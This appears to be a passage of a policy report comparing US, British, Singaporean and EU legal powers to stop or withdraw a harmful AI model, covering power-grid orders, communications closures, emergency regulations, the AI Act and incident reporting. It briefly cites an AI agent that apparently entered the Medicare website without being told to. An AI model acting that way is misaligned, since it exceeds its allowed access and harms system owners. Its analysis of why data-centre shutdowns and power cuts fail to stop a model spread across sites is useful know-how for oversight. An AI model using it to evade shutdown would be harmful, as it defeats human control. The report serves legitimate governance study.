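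In a letter of 26 June, the Commerce Department made exceptions that let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported. Some of these organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure, and they had gone two weeks without a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. If officials had prepared the list of approved organisations in advance, they could have attached it to the first letter.

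The order had very few safeguards. Anthropic received no warning and no written reasons, and the licence requirement was to last "until further notice". An Australian action direction normally allows 24 hours for comment and lapses after 20 days unless the Minister authorises it again. The Fable 5 order ended within 20 days, but only because the Commerce Department chose to end it. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days before the order, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the standards and the procedure. That would also help the government, because a future developer with good lawyers might not comply so readily with an order whose legal basis is so uncertain.

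The order stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. Developers now have a good reason to build reliable nationality checks, so that they can keep serving Americans under another order like this. If they succeed, the next order would leave the model available to every American user, including any who were using it to cause harm.

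## United States emergency powers over electricity, communications and production

The closest American equivalents to the emergency directions in Australia's single statute are spread across separate laws on electricity, communications, industrial production and government computers, two of which date from the 1930s. The electricity law has come closest to being used on AI, because in 2026 the Department of Energy issued a series of emergency orders that covered data centres.

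### Ordering data centres onto their own generators

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. § 824a) lets the Energy Secretary require temporary connections between facilities, and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The Secretary can use this power in wartime, or after finding an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, equipment, fuel or water, or "other causes". The Secretary does not have to give notice or hold a hearing. An order that may conflict with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it.

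Orders under the section normally go to power companies. A federal regulation applies the section to any "entity" that owns or operates facilities for generating, transmitting or distributing electricity. Data centres mainly consume electricity, but large ones usually have backup generators, which the Department of Energy treats as generation it can call on. A data-centre company might dispute this, since the regulation describes a corporate "entity" as a utility.

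The Department of Energy first used the power this way in January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached Texas. Its *Order No. 202-26-01* authorised the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to make data centres and other large sites run their backup generators. ERCOT could do this only as a last resort, when it was about to cut off ordinary customers or had already begun to. The order exempted generators that serve hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment plants and similar critical needs. The Secretary signed it the day ERCOT requested it, and it expired three days later.

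PJM, which manages the grid for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., received a similar order. In its notice about the procedure, PJM read the order as a requirement on generator owners, not a request. Neither operator needed the generators during the storm, according to Bisnow, a property news service.

PJM obtained further orders in May, July, September and October. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) records that PJM came close to using one on the evening of 2 July. The department estimates that the United States has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

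None of these orders was meant to shut down computers. A data centre that complies with one draws less electricity from the grid and burns its own fuel instead, so every model in the building keeps running.

### What a power cut would do to a model

The same generators would hinder a government that tried to stop a model by cutting its electricity. In May, PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026) asked the Department to let local utilities disconnect data centres from the grid, because the buildings would switch to backup power automatically. The Department's order the next day allowed PJM to call on those utilities to implement it as needed. The July order has the same wording and doesn't mention disconnection.

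To stop the model, the government would also have to keep the generators off. Section 202(c) is a poor basis for that because it allows the Secretary to require generation and delivery but does not expressly allow the Secretary to forbid them. The emergency must also concern the supply of electricity. The government could cite "other causes", but every other cause on the list is a shortage or a surge in demand, and a court would probably read the phrase to cover only similar causes. It would therefore be hard to apply the section to a model that was helping criminals rob banks while the grid ran normally.

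If the government found a legal basis to switch off both the grid supply and the generators at one site, it would stop a model that ran only there, as might be the case if a criminal had rented the machines. But a popular commercial model may run at many sites. Suppose a developer serves one from ten equal data centres, each working at 70 per cent of capacity, with software that can send any request to any site. If one site shut down, the other nine could absorb its work by running at about 78 per cent, and most users would notice nothing. The government could close three sites before the other seven were full. If it closed a fourth, the developer would have to turn some customers away or make them wait, but the model would keep running.

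To close all ten sites, the government would have to direct several grid operators and utilities at once, and American electricity law would not apply to any site abroad. The developer could withdraw the model from every site by itself, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The other tenants at each closed site would also lose service. A payroll company with servers in the same hall has no connection with the model, and it may not have paid for a second site. The 2026 orders include an exemption for critical needs. If a stop order included the same exemption, a data centre that stores a hospital's records might claim it, and the model in the same building would keep running. Without the exemption, the hospital would lose access to its records.

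### When the model attacks the grid

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015, fits one kind of AI emergency much better. It applies to a "grid security emergency", which the U.S. Code's *Title 16—Conservation § 824o–1* defines to cover physical attacks, solar storms, electromagnetic pulses and malicious acts carried out by electronic communication. The event must significantly harm the reliability of critical electric infrastructure, or pose an imminent danger of doing so.

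The President must first identify a grid security emergency in writing. The Energy Secretary can then order whatever emergency measures he judges necessary to protect or restore the grid's reliability, without notice or a hearing. The Department of Energy (2018) adopted procedures for issuing these orders. An order lasts 15 days, and the Secretary can reissue it only if the President makes a new written determination each time. The President must also promptly notify Congress. No president is publicly known to have declared a grid security emergency.

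The Secretary can issue orders to any "owner, user, or operator" of critical electric infrastructure, among others. The section doesn't define "user", but a data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts from the high-voltage network is plausibly one. Suppose attackers rent processors in a Virginia data centre and use a model there to break into the control systems of transmission lines. On this reading, the Secretary could order the data centre to disconnect only the attackers' servers. That would be far more precise than cutting the building's power, provided the operator could identify those servers. A developer that only rents machines in the building would be harder to describe as a user of the grid.

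The word "malicious" could also be hard to apply. It describes criminals who direct a model at a substation, but it is less clear that it describes an agent like the one that entered the Medicare website, if nobody had told the agent to break in. The protection for a company that obeys is also narrower than in Australia. It covers breaches of federal power rules and environmental law, so a tenant that lost its servers might still sue for breach of contract.

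### Who loses power first

Texas has decided that new data centres should be among the first customers to lose power in a shortage. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, generally covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts. A site that connects after 2025 must have equipment that lets its utility cut its consumption when the grid operator, ERCOT, begins cutting off customers. After giving notice, ERCOT can also require large sites with backup generators to either run them or reduce their demand.

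The Texas law means that there will at least be a remote switch for cutting a site's grid connection. But the law's trigger is an electricity shortage, and a site with generators can keep running without grid power.

PJM proposed a similar arrangement for its region, in which large new users could connect without bringing matching generation if they agreed to reduce their demand ahead of grid emergencies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, rejected the plan on 9 October. T&D World reported that FERC found the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large users. PJM therefore can't single out data centres for disconnection before homes and hospitals, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. David Rosner,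 a FERC commissioner, thinks data centres without critical functions should lose power first, but says state regulators have to write that rule.

FERC approved a registry of sites that use 50 megawatts or more. Utilities must report each site's location, its power supply and how fast its demand will grow. In an emergency, the registry would help officials find the right building and the utility that serves it, but it won't show which models run there.

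Some data centres may agree to interruptions in advance. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026) reports that in June FERC largely upheld an order requiring PJM to offer new kinds of service to data centres built beside a power plant, if they are willing to limit what they take from the grid in certain conditions. FERC also told the other grid operators it regulates to show that their rules can cope with large users, or to propose new rules.

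### Closing communications in wartime

A government might prefer to cut the data lines, since a model can't reach its users without a network connection. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (*Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* in the U.S. Code) allows the President to close radio stations after proclaiming war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency". The President can close a facility for wire communication only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States.

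Data centres connect to the outside world mostly by cable. In a national emergency short of war, the President could therefore shut down a city's mobile phone masts, but everyone with a fixed line could still use the model. A large AI attack by a foreign state might support a proclamation of a threat of war, but a fraud wave or a faulty medical chatbot would not.

Even in wartime, the government would have to show that the facility is "for wire communication". The cables and routers surely qualify, but the processors that run the model are harder to classify. Closing the cables might be enough, though. An order to close the building's connection would cut off every tenant, but unlike a power cut, it would leave the servers and their logs intact. An agent inside the building would also keep running, and no one outside could use that connection to give it new instructions.

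President Franklin Roosevelt used the radio power three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. His order of 10 December 1941, on the control of radio stations and the priority of communications, stayed in force until 1947. He had no equivalent power to close wire facilities. Eight days after the order, the House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Powers of President with Respect to Wire Communications Systems* (1941) recommended giving him one for war or threatened war, and Congress granted it in January 1942.

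The fines are low by today's standards. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $5,000, or $20,000 if it meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, although individuals can go to prison. The section provides for compensation when the government takes over a facility for its own use, but not when the President only closes it.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other work, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. He can use these powers when national defence requires it, and the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. They can be applied to almost any business in the country. In March 2020 President Donald Trump used the Act to make General Motors produce ventilators.

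The Act could easily reach a developer, but its purpose is to get companies to supply things. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act to make the company provide the model without the restrictions that Anthropic insisted on. Such an order would have removed those restrictions instead of imposing new ones.

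The allocation power is more promising for a government that wants to stop something. The Commerce Department's rules under the Act allow directives requiring a company to refrain from an activity, or to stop using particular facilities for it. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the allocation power to hold back exports of masks and gloves. By analogy, the President might reserve a data centre's processors for defence work, so that the harmful model could no longer run on them.

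But to control a material in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Processors might well be scarce, but the real reason for the order would be the model's behaviour, and a developer could argue in court that the shortage was a pretext. Congress also has to renew most of the Act every few years, so a crisis plan shouldn't assume those powers will be in force.

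The Act is a safer basis for demanding information. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### What the federal cybersecurity agency can order

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue emergency directives, but they bind only civilian agencies of the federal government. When there is a known or reasonably suspected threat to the security of an agency's information, CISA can order any lawful action to protect the affected systems. In December 2020, after Russian intruders had hidden malicious code in a network-management product from SolarWinds, CISA ordered agencies to disconnect the product or switch it off.

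CISA could give a similar order about an AI model that had been compromised. Agencies would have to stop using the model, including in systems that contractors run for them. The order would not bind a hospital, a bank or the model's developer, though many private companies follow CISA's advice.

CISA can't order a private company to switch off a model. Its binding powers over private companies concern information. It can subpoena an internet provider to identify the owner of a vulnerable system, and a 2022 law required it to write rules under which critical-infrastructure companies must report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours.

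### State laws on frontier AI

California and New York have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to release a report with each new frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

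Loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an intrusion like the one at the Medicare website, which hurt nobody, probably wouldn't qualify on that ground. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours.

Both laws rely on civil penalties, and neither gives officials an emergency power to order a model stopped. California came closer in 2024, when its legislature passed a bill requiring developers to be able to shut down a covered model completely and to hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's 2025 law has neither requirement, so officials who received a 24-hour report would have to ask the developer to act.

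## Data centres covered by size or by consequence: the United Kingdom and Singapore

Australia's definition of a critical data centre depends mainly on who the customers are, which leaves out most centres that run general-purpose models. Britain plans to define it by how much electricity a centre's computers can draw, while Singapore defines it by how many organisations would suffer if the service failed. Either test would cover a large AI data centre more easily than Australia's does. But in both Britain and Singapore, the power most likely to stop a harmful model is an older one that doesn't depend on whether the data centre is classed as critical.

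### What critical national infrastructure status does in Britain

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). The designation is an administrative label for sectors the country depends on, such as energy and water. It gives data-centre companies closer contact with officials and priority help from the security agencies in a crisis, but it doesn't let ministers give the companies orders.

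Good Ancestors told the Australian review that the designation had given British data centres duties to manage risks and report incidents. This appears to be a mistake, because data centres have so far been outside British cyber regulation, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, a legal briefing. The duties come from a bill the government introduced on 12 November 2025. The government paper Good Ancestors cites has the same date, so the charity may have confused the bill with the designation.

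### Covering data centres by capacity

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulations from 2018 that require operators in sectors such as energy, transport and health to protect their computer systems. It would cover data centres with a rated IT load (roughly, the most electricity their computing equipment can draw) of at least 1 megawatt. The threshold would be 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" centre, which a company runs solely for its own needs. The bill would also cover foreign companies that provide data centre services in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise the sector.

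One megawatt is a small capacity for an AI data centre. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 processors draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a 1-megawatt centre could hold roughly 100 servers, or 800 processors. The campus that OpenAI and NEXTDC plan in Sydney would be 550 times the threshold. Even if a developer argued that a centre running its own chatbot was an enterprise centre, any building large enough to serve a very popular model would still exceed the higher threshold for enterprise centres.

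Ofcom could determine a centre's capacity before anything went wrong, without finding out who used it or what they ran. But capacity is only a rough guide to a centre's importance. Kanishka Narayan, then the responsible minister, called it a proxy when a committee of MPs examined the bill, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). He said the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller centres that essential services rely on.

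That helps if a hospital depends on a small data centre, but not if criminals rent 200 processors in one to attack banks, because no essential service depends on the criminals. The threshold reasonably reflects what the country might lose if a centre failed, but it is a poor measure of the damage someone could do with the centre's processors.

### Directions for national security

Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated companies for national security purposes. These companies include operators of essential services (including the larger data centres), cloud companies, managed service providers and critical suppliers. Clause 53 would also let the Secretary of State direct the regulators.

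A developer isn't on that list as such, though a regulator might be able to designate one as a critical supplier. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that this could happen if an energy company or a data centre used the developer's model. The regulator would have to designate the developer before the emergency, or very quickly once it began. Two members of the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, suggested a simpler route, an amendment that would add "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates (UK Parliament). It was a probing amendment, used to make the government explain its position.

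When the government introduced the bill, the examples it gave of directions included ordering a company to monitor its systems more closely or to isolate high-risk ones. Suppose a hostile state is using a model in a large data centre near London to break into power companies. The minister might be able to order the centre to isolate the servers that run the model, if the operator can identify them. A health chatbot that recommends unsafe doses would be much harder to stop this way, since bad medical advice isn't normally a national security matter.

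*UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that the government has since proposed binding directions to essential services about risky suppliers, including a possible ban on buying from them. Lord Holmes, another member of the Lords, said ministers could also set up a scheme requiring companies to submit technology contracts to the Cabinet Office before signing, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. These powers could keep a compromised model out of a hospital but, like the vendor power Australia is considering, would leave it running for everyone else.

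### The proposed kill switch

UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) sets out new clause 12, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed in the Commons. The clause would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State an explicit power to direct the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system there. Eleven other MPs sponsored it, and Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, supported it.

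The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. The clause defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

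The best part of the clause was about preparation. It would have required operators to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and practise regularly. A host that can't tell which customer is running a model would have had to solve that problem in advance. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of any shutdown direction. If officials stepped in because an operator wasn't complying, the operator could have asked the High Court to cancel their action or award compensation.

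The definitions were much weaker. Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, said the amendment would help when people used British data centres for cyberattacks or developed superintelligent AI on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the clause applied only to AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in Britain, or to essential services. It would not have covered criminals who kept their attack model to themselves, or a laboratory that hadn't released its superintelligent system. It also would not have covered the chatbot with the dangerous advice, because the chatbot hadn't compromised any network.

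The government didn't endorse the clause, and the Commons passed the bill without it. Lord Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the Lords, calling them a "vital safety net" against a runaway system, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected his amendment as well, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

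This is true, but it doesn't address more ordinary emergencies. If a model in a British data centre is attacking British banks, stopping it there would help even if other copies exist abroad. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 also showed that one model can be stopped without turning off the rest.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot raises a better objection in the TechRadar article *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. Large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared equipment, so shutting it all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. This is a strong argument against closing data centres, but a weaker one against withdrawing a single named model, which both the Sobel clause and an ordinary developer's controls would allow.

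Ministers may also have been cautious because Britain depends on foreign companies' willingness to sell frontier general-purpose models there. As Smith points out, it has no developer of its own that makes them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. A broad shutdown power might increase that figure, though companies would probably care less about a narrow emergency power than about routine regulation.

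### What the government added instead

On 19 October 2026 the government proposed its own AI amendment, aimed at understanding incidents and preventing repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Accounts of its breadth differ. Smith describes very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece for the radio station LBC, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Neither describes a power to stop a model.

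Miller, whose company HelmGuard works on AI security, objects that near misses would still be reported voluntarily, if at all. He also says that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. A minister who can't readily give an example in a debate may find it even harder to apply the clause during an incident.

The Lords added the AI clause, and MPs had debated the bill again by late November. At that point there was no public report that it had received royal assent, the last step before it becomes law. Many of its duties will still need further regulations after assent, and ComplianceHub.Wiki, a compliance website, doesn't expect those duties to have much practical effect until around 2028.

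### Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act

The UK government could already use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to stop a model. It lets the government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that can apply to anyone, including a company that owns no infrastructure and hasn't been designated by a regulator.

Section 19 of the Act defines three kinds of emergency. The first is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, through loss of life, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption to money, food, water, energy, communications, transport or health services. The second is a threat of serious damage to the environment. The third is war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security.

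The unsafe chatbot could qualify under the first kind, because illness counts even if the patients do not fill a hospital. The government would still have to consider the damage serious. Several hundred severe poisonings in two days would be a fairly strong case, and deaths would strengthen it. An AI attack that stopped bank payments could qualify as a disruption to the supply of money.

Large-scale espionage, the example Good Ancestors gave the Australian review, fits badly because spying is neither war nor terrorism and may not injure anyone or interrupt any service. A model that helped criminals defraud pensioners would also be a difficult case, since the victims would lose their money but the banks would still be working normally.

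Section 21 sets three further conditions. The emergency must have occurred, be occurring or be about to occur. The new rules must be necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some part of it, and the need for them must be urgent. The government can act even if another law deals with the same matter, provided that relying on that law would risk serious delay or that it "might be insufficiently effective". This test is easier to satisfy than the equivalent Australian condition.

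The regulations can then do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. They can prohibit specified activities, allow officials to requisition or destroy property, and make it an offence to disobey a direction. The government could therefore forbid anyone to offer or run a named model in the United Kingdom and authorise a minister to give detailed directions to its developer and hosts. A direction could exempt hospitals that needed time to switch to another system. If a host refused, officials could requisition its servers.

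So the regulations could require a developer to withdraw a model, at least from British users and British machines. They would be much less effective against a developer with no staff or property in Britain. The Act requires the regulations to specify which parts of the United Kingdom they apply to, so they are a poor basis for ordering a company to switch off a model in California. Officials could tell British internet providers to block the service, but some users would get around the block, and copies of an open-weight model would keep running.

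The penalties are also light. An offence under the regulations carries at most three months in prison, plus a fine. Taking over the servers or blocking the service would put more pressure on a large company.

The safeguards are stronger than in any of the American or Australian powers that could stop a model:

- The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice. A senior minister can make them alone only if waiting would cause serious delay.
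- Each measure must be in due proportion to the part of the emergency it deals with.
- The government must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and either way they lapse after 30 days, though the government can make new ones.
- The regulations can't amend the Human Rights Act, and a court can strike them down if they breach it.
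- They can't ban strikes or force anyone into military service.

Some of the requirements are clearly suited to floods and fuel shortages. The regulations must provide for an emergency coordinator in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and in every English region they cover. Stopping one chatbot across the whole country would therefore involve appointing twelve coordinators, even though most would have no part in stopping it.

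No government is publicly known to have used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when ministers relied on public health law and a new Act. That makes it a risky first choice for a fast-moving AI incident unless officials have drafted the regulations beforehand. They could draft them now and leave the names of the model and the companies blank.

### Singapore's test of consequences

Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to create a category called foundational digital infrastructure, which covers cloud computing and data-centre services. Under section 18G, the Commissioner of Cybersecurity can designate a major provider of such a service if losing the service could disrupt "a large number of businesses or organisations in Singapore" that "rely on or are enabled by" it (quoted by Good Ancestors).

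Australia's customer test can miss a hospital that uses a cloud company only through a software firm. In Singapore the hospital would still count towards the total, because the phrase "enabled by" covers work that depends on the service.

A cooling failure at an Equinix data centre in Singapore in October 2023 shows why it makes sense to look at consequences. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions at DBS and Citibank didn't go through. The failure directly affected only those two banks, but it also affected the shops and customers who relied on them. Because a cooling fault isn't a cyberattack, the government began work on a separate Digital Infrastructure Act to cover such failures.

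Singapore's test is harder to apply because it requires working out who depends on each data centre. Ofcom can learn a building's capacity from its operator, but the Commissioner needs evidence about businesses several steps down the supply chain, some of which don't know which data centre they are using. The test also counts only businesses and organisations, not individuals. A data centre might not qualify if it ran a chatbot that two million Singaporeans used only at home, however much they depended on it.

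Designation mainly brings duties to follow cybersecurity standards and report incidents. Singapore has been bringing the 2024 amendments into force in stages, and section 18G may not be in force yet. This hardly matters in an emergency, because the strongest power is in a different section and doesn't depend on designation.

### Emergency measures that can reach anyone

Section 23 of the Cybersecurity Act lets the responsible minister sign a certificate directing any person or organisation to take emergency measures. Recipients can include a developer, a host, a landlord or a customer, which is a wider range than Australia's action direction covers.

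The Minister must be satisfied that the measures are necessary to deal with a serious and imminent threat to an essential service, or to Singapore's national security, defence, foreign relations, economy, public health, public safety or public order. The section requires neither Parliament's approval nor a fixed expiry date. A person who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces up to ten years in prison, compared with up to three months in Britain.

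However, the measures themselves must be for preventing, detecting or countering a threat to computers. If a model is breaking into hospital networks, an order to withdraw it counters a threat to the hospitals' computers and should be lawful. If the model is giving patients dangerous advice, public health is at risk, but the computers are all working and nobody has broken into them. A lawyer might argue that the faulty update threatened the chatbot's computer system, but that would stretch a law meant to protect computers from unauthorised access and attack.

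The section does not clearly allow the Minister to enforce a certificate against a developer with no presence in Singapore. The Minister could instead direct a local data centre or telecommunications company, though such directions are usually less precise.

### A public chatbot in both countries

Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre runs one general-purpose model for a popular chatbot. Most users are students and office workers, and a few thousand small businesses have built the model into their products. In Britain, the bill would cover the centre automatically because of its size. In Singapore, the Commissioner could designate its operator because of the small businesses, but would first have to show that enough of them would be disrupted, without counting the students.

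The emergency powers compare as follows. The British bill is in the table as the government has proposed it.

| | British bill, Part 4 | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | Singapore, section 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A national security need | Serious damage to welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism | A serious and imminent threat to an essential service or national interest |
| Addressee | Regulated companies and their regulators | Anyone the regulations cover | Any person or organisation named in the certificate |
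| Permitted action | Steps to protect important computer systems | Almost anything an Act could require | Measures against a threat to computers |
| Main limit in time | Not a fixed short period | 7 days without Parliament's approval, 30 days with it | None fixed in the section |

If criminals used the chatbot's model to attack banks, Singapore's minister would have the simplest task, needing only one certificate to order the developer to close the criminals' accounts or withdraw the model. A British minister could make emergency regulations if the attacks threatened the supply of money. Once Part 4 was in force, the minister could also direct the data centre if national security was at stake.

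If the chatbot began recommending unsafe doses, the positions would be reversed. The British government could forbid the company from offering the model until it had fixed the fault, and would have a week to persuade Parliament that the ban was justified. Singapore's minister could name the developer in a certificate and threaten its managers with prison, but would struggle to identify a computer that the order protected.

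## The European Union's power to restrict or withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act regulates the companies that develop general-purpose models, so regulators don't first have to establish that a data centre or a bank is critical infrastructure. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask a developer to withdraw a model from all 27 member states. It has had the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and does so through its AI Office, which has sole authority over these models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Foreign developers must also follow the rules if they offer their models in the EU.

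### Four powers over a developer

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents a developer has to keep, or anything else it needs to check compliance. The Commission doesn't need evidence of harm to make a request. The European Commission's *Article 91* text requires the request to include its legal basis, purpose and a deadline, and requires the developer to answer.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model itself, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, if the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or if the Office is investigating a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under *Commission Implementing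 Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the model weights and access to the machines that host them. In May 2026, the Commission still relied on developers to offer access. OpenAI had offered access to a new model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

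Article 93 matters most in a crisis. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission can request that a developer:

- comply with its basic duties, such as documentation
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

Oddly, Article 93 of the AI Act requires an evaluation before the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, but not before it can take the more severe step of asking for a model's withdrawal. A developer could argue that the Act's preamble describes withdrawal as a way to enforce the developer's duties, so the Commission should have to identify a duty the developer has neglected. No court is known to have settled this.

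Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that refuses one of these requests. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes. A developer with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million, whereas an Australian court could fine a company only about A$200,000 for defying an action direction. The Commission can't seize servers or switch a model off itself, so it relies on the threat of a fine.

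Before sending an information request or asking for a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This would suit a developer that can quickly undo a bad update. The AI Office doesn't have to open a dialogue, so a developer can't insist on one to gain time.

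### From a warning to a withdrawal

A case can begin with the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The route from their warning to a withdrawal would normally look like this:

1. A majority of the panel votes to issue a "qualified alert" about a concrete risk at EU level. This takes 31 votes when every seat is filled.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert and decide whether to act, under the rules in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025).
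3. The Commission requests information and sets the deadline.
4. If necessary, the AI Office evaluates the model. It sets a time limit for access, but has no deadline for finishing.
5. The Commission tells the developer what it plans to request. Under a rule borrowed from EU product law, the developer normally has at least 10 working days to respond, though the Commission can skip this in an urgent case.

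The Act has no overall deadline. If the AI Office took its full two weeks, gave the developer two more to answer, tested the model for four weeks and then allowed 10 working days for comment, the withdrawal request would go out ten weeks after the alert.

The Commission could move much faster. It doesn't need an alert to use its powers, and the wording of Article 93 lets it request a withdrawal without an evaluation. It also has an emergency power outside Article 93.

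### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Commission's implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. These measures expressly include keeping a model off the market. The regulation sets no minimum notice period, so the Commission could in principle issue an order on the day it learned of the danger.

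The Commission must first make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", which means that the developer appears to have broken the Act. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce those risks, so a dangerous model may well be evidence of a breach. The requirement could be a serious obstacle to acting against smaller models, whose developers mostly have duties about documentation and copyright. If a small model began recommending unsafe doses of medicine, its developer might not have broken any rule that the Commission could cite.

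A developer may also be able to challenge the power in court. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, and the Commission created them in a regulation based on two provisions about the procedure for evaluations and fines. Such a regulation can fill in the details of the AI Act but can't add to it. The developer could argue that the power to ban a product is more than a detail, and that Article 101 doesn't list defying an interim measure as a ground for a fine.

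The regulation doesn't limit how long an interim measure lasts. A developer facing a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but that period doesn't apply to interim measures. A developer ordered to withdraw a model would have to rely mainly on the EU courts for protection, and would have to keep the model off the market while its case was pending unless a judge suspended the order.

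### When developers must report an incident

The Commission can act quickly only if someone tells it about the danger. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets deadlines for these reports, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

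| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

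The two-day deadline applies only if the disruption is irreversible. If a model shut down a hospital's booking system for a day, the developer might have 15 days to report it, or longer if nobody was seriously hurt. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta hasn't. Meta still has to report without undue delay.

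A five-day deadline would have removed most of the 30 days that OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion.

### What the Commission has done so far

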